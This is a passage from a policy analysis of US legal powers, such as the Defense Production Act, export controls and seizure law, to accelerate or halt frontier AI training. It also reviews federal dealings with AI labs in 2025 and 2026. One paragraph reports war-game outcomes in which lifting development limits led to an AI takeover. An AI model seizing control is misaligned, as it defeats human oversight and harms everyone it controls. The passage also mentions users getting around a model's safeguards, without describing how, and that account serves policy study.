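The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits the companies to safety controls and audits. It is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. To slow it, Washington would need a rule that every lab had to follow.

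A foreign rival would limit how slow a pace that rule could set. In the two-country model, a follower racing at full speed would overtake American labs after about 13.6 months if they kept to the 69-month pace. The slowest steady pace that keeps American labs ahead takes 47 months, and by then their lead is almost gone. Washington could therefore set any pace from 18 to 47 months without American labs being overtaken. The companies would choose 18 months if left to themselves, so a binding federal rule could make a large difference even if companies paid for everything.

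The federal government could also speed up a breakout by merging the labs' compute. The companion paper doesn't model a merger; each lab in it has its own chips, and adding a lab adds more. The five leading American labs together have about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. By Gan's formula, a merged project with that advantage would finish in 11.8 months instead of 18 while still using half its compute for research. A separate lab would need 14.6 months even if it used 95 percent of its compute for research.

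Compute would keep growing during the merger. The merged project would finish before an ordinary 18-month race if the merger took less than about ten months, and before the fastest race if it took less than about five months. This assumes that one organization could use all the chips as efficiently as five separate ones, which is doubtful.

Separate companies would probably start a breakout sooner than a federal project, though the federal project might finish sooner. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a six-month gap between companies could become an enormous difference in capability during a surge. A company that restarted while its competitors waited for permission might therefore gain a lead that they could never close. That would give every company a strong reason to press Washington for an early restart date, or to start without permission.

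Neither of Gan's papers can show whether Washington would give in, because neither lets labs and governments respond to each other.

The AI Futures Project has run roughly 100 role-playing games involving companies and governments. The games usually start without any agreement, and in most of them the President and the companies struggle for power while the companies race each other. About ten games started with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of those, Kokotajlo said, a new administration lifted the limits after a few years, and development then ran quickly to superintelligence and an AI takeover. The government decided to restart development in those games, but a few games among people who study AI risk are weak evidence of what a real President would do.

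## The legal powers Washington could use to start, steer or stop companies

Washington's ability to resist pressure from companies, or to apply its own, depends partly on what it may lawfully order. Existing law lets the President require a company to fill federal orders before its other work, cut off some of its foreign users and demand information about its training runs. But no statute clearly lets the President stop Americans from training a model in the United States, or force a company to train one. Most of the laws that might apply are decades old, and courts have rarely considered how they apply to AI.

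| Power | Main effect | What the government can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: financing | Raises investment | Offer grants, loans and promises to buy | Congress must provide the money |
| Federal land and electricity | Raises investment, redirects power | Lease sites on conditions, direct electricity in an emergency | Companies can build on private land |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Redirects capacity | Put defense orders ahead of others | The government pays, and companies can usually refuse work they don't normally do |
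| Defense Production Act: allocation | Redirects capacity, might block | Control who gets materials, services and facilities | Hardly used since the Korean War |
| Export controls | Slow or block | Require a license before foreigners get a technology | Don't reach training by American staff |
| Emergency economic powers | Slow or block | Block dealings that involve foreign interests | Need a foreign threat, and exempt informational materials |
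| Procurement conditions | Steer or slow | Set terms for federal contractors | A company can give up the contract |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | Obtain information | Require reports on training and safety tests | Don't restrict the training itself |

### The Defense Production Act and its expiry date

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, a Korean War law, gives Washington the broadest of these powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three surviving parts: Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers financing, and Title VII includes the power to demand information. The original act also allowed the President to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

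The rest of the act is mostly temporary. Congress had extended it to September 30, 2026, but *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that it was set to expire in December. The exact date may be December 11, the date to which a stopgap funding bill extended an expiring cybersecurity law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A House bill would extend the DPA by five years.

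Congress usually renews the Defense Production Act, but the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the earlier lapse, which included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on other military procurement laws to get supplies first. Four sections never expire, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets competitors cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Companies could therefore pool compute voluntarily with Washington's help even if the President had lost the power to order them to.

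### Raising total investment

Title III is the most direct way to add capacity. The second Trump administration has used the DPA to increase mineral and energy production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that some of the money was going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The government could use the same power to back a promise to buy memory chips or turbines. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. If so, the main limit on Title III is how much Congress appropriates.

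Washington could also remove legal costs. In *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, the lawyer Stewart Baker (2025) urged Trump to use the DPA to end the threat of copyright suits like the one Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. The act protects companies from damages for actions they take to comply with an order under it. Copyright owners would presumably argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation.

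The government has more control over companies that build on federal land, because it can write conditions into their leases. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure would have required developers on federal sites to buy some American-made chips, but President Trump revoked it that July. A lease could also require a company to report large training runs. Companies that disliked the terms could build elsewhere, though some might accept them to get a site with a quick power connection.

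Energy counts as a strategic material under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which supports priority orders for power equipment, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025). The Federal Power Act also lets the Energy Secretary order plants to run and utilities to deliver power in an emergency. In 2025 the Energy Department used this authority to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. It could use the same authority to direct electricity to one data center and away from other customers, although a court might doubt that a slow training run was an electricity emergency.

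These powers all make investment cheaper or faster, but none clearly lets the President order a company such as Microsoft or Google to build a data center with its own money.

### Redirecting existing capacity

The government's power to place priority orders under the Defense Production Act is legally well established. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these orders as the part of the act that the government uses regularly, including for software and IT services. The Pentagon could place such an order with a cloud company and be served before its commercial customers.

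The government would have to pay, but renting is much cheaper than building. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year. At that rate, a 39-day training run the size of Grok 3's on Colossus 1 would cost at most $1.6 billion. That is twice the combined maximum value of the Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025, but a small fraction of the cost of a new gigawatt site.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power goes further, letting the President distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used the act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, think a generous reading might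 let the President require cloud providers to put vetted customers first or refuse unvetted ones. On that reading, Washington could give several companies' clusters to one lab, and pooling them this way would speed up a breakout most.

A court might well reject that reading, because there are few precedents. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense. AI chips could probably meet that test. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit such control to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. With the extension, control could last about as long as the whole 18-month period of rapid progress in Gan's model, so the limit would hardly constrain the government during a breakout.

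### Seizure and the steel mills case

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle to taking over data centers outright. That April, hours before a planned strike, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order had to be authorized by a statute or the Constitution and was authorized by neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

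Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*. Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. A President who seized data centers today would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress deliberately let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse a year after the ruling.

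The one remaining route is the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the President place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and take over the plant if its owner refuses. The Court pointed out that Truman hadn't used this law. The law would fit a drone factory well, but it is an open question whether a trained model is an "article" and a data center a "plant". The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for whatever it took.

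Timing weakens the protection that *Youngstown* gives companies. The Court ruled 55 days after the seizure, and the government held the mills for nearly all of that time, which is long enough to finish a 39-day training run. The steel companies' own managers kept the mills running, though, and a government that seized a data center would need similar cooperation from the people who operate it.

### Ordering a company to train a model

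The hardest legal question about the DPA is whether it could force a company to make something it doesn't want to make. That question became urgent in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

The government's case starts with the text of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require any capable company to accept and perform a contract, and which defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that companies can be made to accept orders for products they don't ordinarily supply. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A large company could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

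James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to give the President that power. Rozenshtein adds that the Commerce Department's own rules let companies reject orders for an item they don't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require clear authorization from Congress before accepting a claim of vast economic power. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the DPA to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe.

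The result would depend on what officials demanded. If they only wanted an existing model without the company's contractual limits on its use, they could argue that they were asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service it sold. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government here, but he thinks an order to retrain a model looks much more like a demand for a new product.

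The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York ruled against the FBI, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI relied on a much weaker law than the DPA. But forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment problem, because a company might argue that its training choices are a form of expression, though lawyers disagree about that too.

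An order for a larger version of the models a lab already makes would be easier to defend than an order to strip out safeguards. Its legal basis would still be shaky, because labs mostly sell access to models they train for themselves, rather than training models for customers. Either order would bind the company, not its researchers. They could resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would prevent the government from making them stay. Researchers who stayed unwillingly could do the work badly, and officials might not notice.

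Washington would probably not need to establish that it can legally force a lab to train a model. It could order compute, which is an existing product, from a cloud company and hire a willing lab to do the training. It would need to force a lab only if every capable lab refused, or if the one that refused had methods the others lacked.

### Slowing or blocking a company

**Export controls** are the fastest way to restrict an AI company. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter that immediately requires a license. In June 2026 it used one to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as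 fairly routine for sales of chip technology to China but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal dispute is about what counts as an export. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is a "deemed export" to that person's country only if the technology is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who prompts a model never sees its weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Officials could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rule doesn't cover compiled software even though people can reverse engineer it.

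Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of technology they exist to control, with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible and suggests that the rules might cover particular outputs, such as information needed for a cyberattack. A company's chances in court are worse than any doubt about that authority suggests, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

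Even a valid export-control order would not stop American citizens from training a model. It could slow them, because export controls apply most clearly to model weights, and labs employ many foreign researchers who need access to them. Cutting off foreign customers would also reduce the revenue that pays for training. But a lab with enough cash and American staff could keep training.

**Emergency economic powers** have a similar gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a President who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Officials might try to use it against a lab with foreign investors or customers, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include models and their outputs. Using it against purely domestic training would also risk a court ruling like the one that ended the tariffs. A separate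 2019 emergency order on communications technology covers imports from foreign adversaries.

The Communications Act, an older law, may go further. It lets a President who proclaims a war or a threat of war close or take control of wire communication facilities. Nobody has tested whether this power extends to data centers, and lawyers have argued for years about whether it covers the internet.

**Procurement** lets Washington influence companies without compelling them. Lawfare reported that in January 2026 the Pentagon directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. The direct loss to the supplier may be small, since the Pentagon's AI contracts are worth little compared with the companies' commercial revenue, but exclusion can also drive away defense contractors that use the supplier's models. Companies with large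 federal cloud or launch businesses have more to lose. The First Amendment limits the government's freedom to punish a contractor for its views.

### Obtaining information

Washington has already used the Defense Production Act to get information from AI companies. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with safety test results and the steps they took to protect model weights. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covers the start of the safety reporting. Critics said the act was meant for securing supplies, but nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it in January 2025.

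A President could quickly bring back the requirement if the act was in force. The Paperwork Reduction Act can add most of a year's delay when officials want to ask ten or more companies the same questions, but they can sometimes avoid this by asking fewer companies. Reports alone would not stop a run, but officials would learn from them when one had started, and every other power here depends on knowing that.

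Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, relies on a voluntary framework for sharing and reviewing frontier models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, companies are cooperating because of what officials might do to them rather than because the law clearly requires it.

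### Secrecy law

The government has no power to classify most of what an AI lab discovers. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. That excludes a lab's own research but includes work under a federal contract, so a company that agreed to even a modest contract could bring part of its project under secrecy rules.

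Invention secrecy orders can cover private work. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. The orders last up to a year, the government can renew them, and about 6,000 have been in force in recent years. But the power applies only if a lab seeks a patent, so a lab can avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

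The Atomic Energy Act is much stronger. Information on the design of nuclear weapons, or on making the material for them, is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private company or a university with no government support. The Act would apply to a model's output that revealed how to build a nuclear bomb, but it doesn't cover methods for training AI. Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify private AI research in the same way.

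Even the nuclear rule has had only one direct test in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would meet it.

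Courts would probably give more protection to a paper explaining a training method than to a file of model weights, because people use the paper to communicate with each other, while the weights mainly instruct a machine. Washington might therefore find it easier to stop a lab from releasing a model than to stop its researchers from explaining how they made it.

### What would need new legislation

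A general requirement to get a license before training would need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher argue that the DPA can't authorize one because its purpose is to increase supplies, and that the major questions doctrine would apply to an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. Just Security also expects courts to block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. According to the law firm K&L Gates, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, but a President can revoke an executive order at any time.

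Congress would also have to act before the government could treat private AI research as born secret, or requisition data centers in cases the narrow military procurement laws don't cover. The government would probably need legislation to have clear control over foreigners' remote use of American models, too. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

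A new statute could still be too slow if it left the details to ordinary rulemaking. By Mark and Scher's figures, a major rule can go through 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. Those steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting, which is about as long as the 8.6-month response window after a one-year pause in Gan's model. Agencies can skip public comment for military matters or emergencies. Congress could also exempt an AI agency from most of these steps, which would be safer to do before an agreement lapsed than during a race.

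If Congress had passed a law to enforce the agreement, and that law remained in force after the agreement ended, Washington would already have clear legal power to block training. Without such a law, officials would have to improvise. They could claim a computing cluster's capacity for defense work, bar a lab's foreign staff from accessing its model weights and threaten its government contracts. A judge might block any of these measures within days or take weeks to rule. Companies often give in to a credible threat before a court has ruled.

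Existing law therefore gives Washington something close to a veto even if it contributes little money, but the government has to act before training is finished. Afterward, it could still restrict the model's release, but the company could keep using the model internally, including to develop the next one. A large training run can take less than six weeks, so officials who learned of it from the company's announcement would be too late.

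## Predictions of a federal takeover and the record of 2025 and 2026

Washington's legal powers matter only if officials are willing to use them. Some forecasters expected the federal government to take over AI development, but by December 2026 it had not. It had kept new models from two leading labs off the open market, Anthropic's for 18 days and OpenAI's for at least 12. Neither action stopped a training run. Companies still decided when to start training runs, and Anthropic had just postponed one without a federal order.

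### The case for an inevitable government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in 2024, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, as officials came to see AI as a decisive military technology, and he expected the national security agencies to become heavily involved. He predicted some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

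Aschenbrenner didn't think this required literal nationalization. The labs might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies. He pointed out that even this arrangement would leave far more in private hands than is usual for such a powerful weapon. Companies that make parts for nuclear weapons, for example, never possess a finished one.

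He gave several reasons why the government would have to step in, the strongest of which was security. He argued that no private company could hold off a full Chinese espionage effort without government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for its data centers. He also expected officials to refuse to let a chief executive command the most powerful military technology in the world. He thought competing labs would find it hard to slow down for safety, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week. In his view, only a government could organize allies and stop hostile states from building the same technology.

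Federal inaction in 2025 is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expected the government to start slowly. He compared this to the Covid pandemic, when within weeks Congress went from doing very little to approving spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941.

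The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar conclusion based on the rivalry with China. It proposed a Manhattan Project-style program, for which it wanted Congress to give AI and cloud companies multiyear contracts and put AI equipment in the highest category for defense priority orders. Congress has not funded such a program. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is far smaller.

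### Why such a project might never come

Critics can accept most of Aschenbrenner's claims about AI and still reject his prediction of a federal takeover. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, but the United States never had a Manhattan Project for any of them. Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with secrecy only in the last few steps. For example, anyone can buy the electricity used to build a B-2 bomber, but building one also requires the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of the production chain and is the only customer.

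The case for a federal takeover depends mainly on how much secret work it takes to turn a general AI model into a weapon. If it takes a lot, the government can buy models like any other customer and guard only its own applications. It has a strong reason to control the model itself if very little work is needed.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organizations defending their networks, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards were therefore the main difference between a commercial product and something close to a cyberweapon. This is some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view on the crux, but it doesn't show that the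 government had to take over the lab. Officials could restrict who used the model, which was much easier, and they soon did.

Another objection is that the government might act too late. If officials became alarmed only after many companies had the chips and methods to build dangerous systems, seizing one lab would not help for long. A partial answer is that the government could exert control without a grand project. It could offer a lab protection from spies in return for a say in its decisions, or threaten it with harsh consequences for ignoring advice. Federal conduct in 2026 looked more like this than like the Manhattan Project.

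*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argued that China would respond to a United States project meant to secure lasting dominance, possibly by sabotaging it. That is a reason not to start such a project, but the paper does not predict that nobody will. The reason would be stronger after a treaty lapse, because Beijing would probably see a new federal project as more threatening than companies expanding their existing data centers.

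### Who gave way in 2026

The main federal dealings with AI companies in 2026 show no consistent winner.

| Date | Proposal or demand | Who gave way | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Pentagon demands Anthropic's models without the company's limits on military use | Neither side | A ban on federal use, which Anthropic challenged in court |
| May–June | The White House seeks 90 days of early access to new models | The White House, which settles for 30 | Nothing on companies |
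| June 12–30 | Officials want Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Mostly Anthropic | An export license requirement |
| June 26–July 8 | Officials ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | No formal order |
| August | The administration completes a framework for early access | Unclear, because the text is secret | Officially nothing |
| September 29 | Trump and company leaders sign a safety accord | Companies accept audits, and Trump accepts self-policing | Nothing |
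| October | A Pentagon official threatens more export controls | Nobody yet | Nothing |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Air Force Times reported that in the last week of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of the models. If it refused, he threatened to cancel the contract, exclude the company as a security risk, or compel it under the Defense Production Act. The last two threats were inconsistent, since they treated Anthropic as both a security risk and a supplier the military needed.

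Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave them six months to switch, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon also labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, although an appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, ruled out Anthropic's return, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

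The government punished Anthropic but never used the Defense Production Act to compel it. A company with enough private customers could therefore refuse the military and survive. Losing a contract worth at most $200 million did not scare off Anthropic's investors. Seven months later, its leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

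Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting AI for classified work. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for such work within about a day. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, a single lab can't stop the government from acting by withholding its own model.

That would change if one lab were far ahead. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defense leaders were startled to realize how indispensable Anthropic had become and what they risked by losing access. During a breakout, such dependence would give the leading lab more bargaining power, but it would also give officials a stronger reason to take control of the lab.

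### Eighteen days of export controls

While the administration fought Anthropic in court, it was negotiating with the whole industry over early access to new models. In May it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a plan for labs to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, The Information reported. Companies complained of overregulation, and the White House dropped the draft. The order Trump signed on June 2 asked for only 30 days of voluntary early access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. It assigned the National Security Agency to decide, with help from classified tests, which models the arrangement would cover. The order's binding parts, such as a 30-day deadline for securing defense networks, applied to federal agencies.

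Lobbying had cut the government's request by two-thirds. Ten days later, the same administration took Anthropic's newest models off the market.

In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report based on anonymous officials, Cai and Haslett (2026) describe how quickly the government acted. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials spent about a day pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Friday.

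The order required a license before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Until then, foreign researchers at Anthropic had needed a license to use the company's strongest model, so the order may have slowed research as well as sales.

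Anthropic said the evidence against Fable 5 was thin because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The administration's complaint was partly about trust. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the warning.

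Anthropic made several concessions before the government lifted the controls on June 30. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, technical staff to help test them, and a significant amount of compute for federal research. Some of these concessions expanded work the two sides were already doing.

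Observers disagree about why the controls ended. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that they were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Another reading is that officials lifted them because Anthropic had given them what they wanted. If competition ended the controls, a similar order during a breakout might last much longer against a lab with no close rival. But if Anthropic's concessions ended them, the order would last until the lab agreed to terms, however many rivals it had.

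This episode comes closest to the evidence that would count most against a company-led breakout, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling the models and stopped because Washington required it. S&P Global reported that the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said no interagency review had taken place or was necessary. A single department could therefore act within a day of a warning. But Anthropic had already trained the model, and 18 days is about 7 percent of the 8.6-month response window that follows a one-year pause in Gan's model.

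### The emerging licensing system

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is a clearer test of federal influence, because the company was not in a public feud with the administration. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

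No order compelled OpenAI to wait, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had described the June order from the start as an involuntary system of preapproval, and treated the two cases as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion. It argues that officials were in effect licensing models by deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it.

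Two releases are weak evidence for that claim. The text that might settle it is unavailable, because the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by Conner (2026), lists basic things the public still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing claim.

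Even in the strongest version of that claim, the license covers only a model's release. OpenAI showed officials a finished model, and nothing in either case suggests that a company needed federal permission to begin training or to use a new model in its own research. In a breakout, training and internal use would matter more than public release.

The September accord left even decisions about release to the companies, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but the signatories that Basu lists do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which own a large share of the country's AI chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished achievement.

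Trump had political reasons both to restrain AI companies and to leave them alone. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

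### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Michael among its members. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump assigned it to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

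Two weeks later, Michael promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The June controls made the threat credible. Labs also learned from them how to limit the damage from a similar order. For example, they could check users' nationality before releasing a model, so that the order would not force a worldwide shutdown.

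By the end of 2026, an intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy, the NSA was testing models, and a Pentagon official was publicly threatening labs. Aschenbrenner had the timing roughly right. He had also suggested that autonomous hacking might be the shock that would make Washington take AI seriously, and the administration changed its approach after Anthropic announced in April an earlier Mythos model that was very good at hacking.

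His forecast has been less accurate about the form of the government's involvement. The labs have not merged, and their researchers have not moved to a secure site. Congress has not provided trillions of dollars, and investors have made that less necessary by paying for the data centers. He expected Congress to be closely involved, but the President and a few officials have acted largely without it. The project he described still has until 2028 to appear. But his definition is loose enough to include a "voluntary" merger or a set of defense contracts, so people may disagree about whether it has appeared.

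### Federal stakes in technology companies

Federal ownership has gone further with chips than with AI models. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by turning grants it had already promised into shares, but took no seat on the board. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Pentagon was thinking about stakes in large defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, one of Aschenbrenner's models for how the government might deal with AI labs.

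A passive stake like the one in Intel would be expensive and would give the federal government no say over what a lab trained. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so 10 percent would cost $140 billion, more than seven times the broad count of annual federal AI money. Congress would have to provide the money unless the company handed over shares in exchange for something else, such as an export license or access to federal land.

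In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centers, then withdrew the remark after criticism. Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A guarantee would have given officials a reason to attach conditions to OpenAI's expansion. Without one, the pace of that expansion depended mostly on private lenders and investors.

### Companies that slow themselves down

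Anthropic provided the clearest recent example of a company setting its own pace. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted more time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

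The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on stronger ones. This delay restricts internal use, which none of the known federal actions had done directly.

The training delay probably has little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors do not have to wait. The estimate fits Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them, although both calculations rest on little data.

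The delay shows that Anthropic, which had the money and chips for a frontier run, was free to decide when to start it, though a voluntary delay is weak evidence about federal power. Nothing in the public record suggests that the federal government would have stopped another lab from starting six weeks early.

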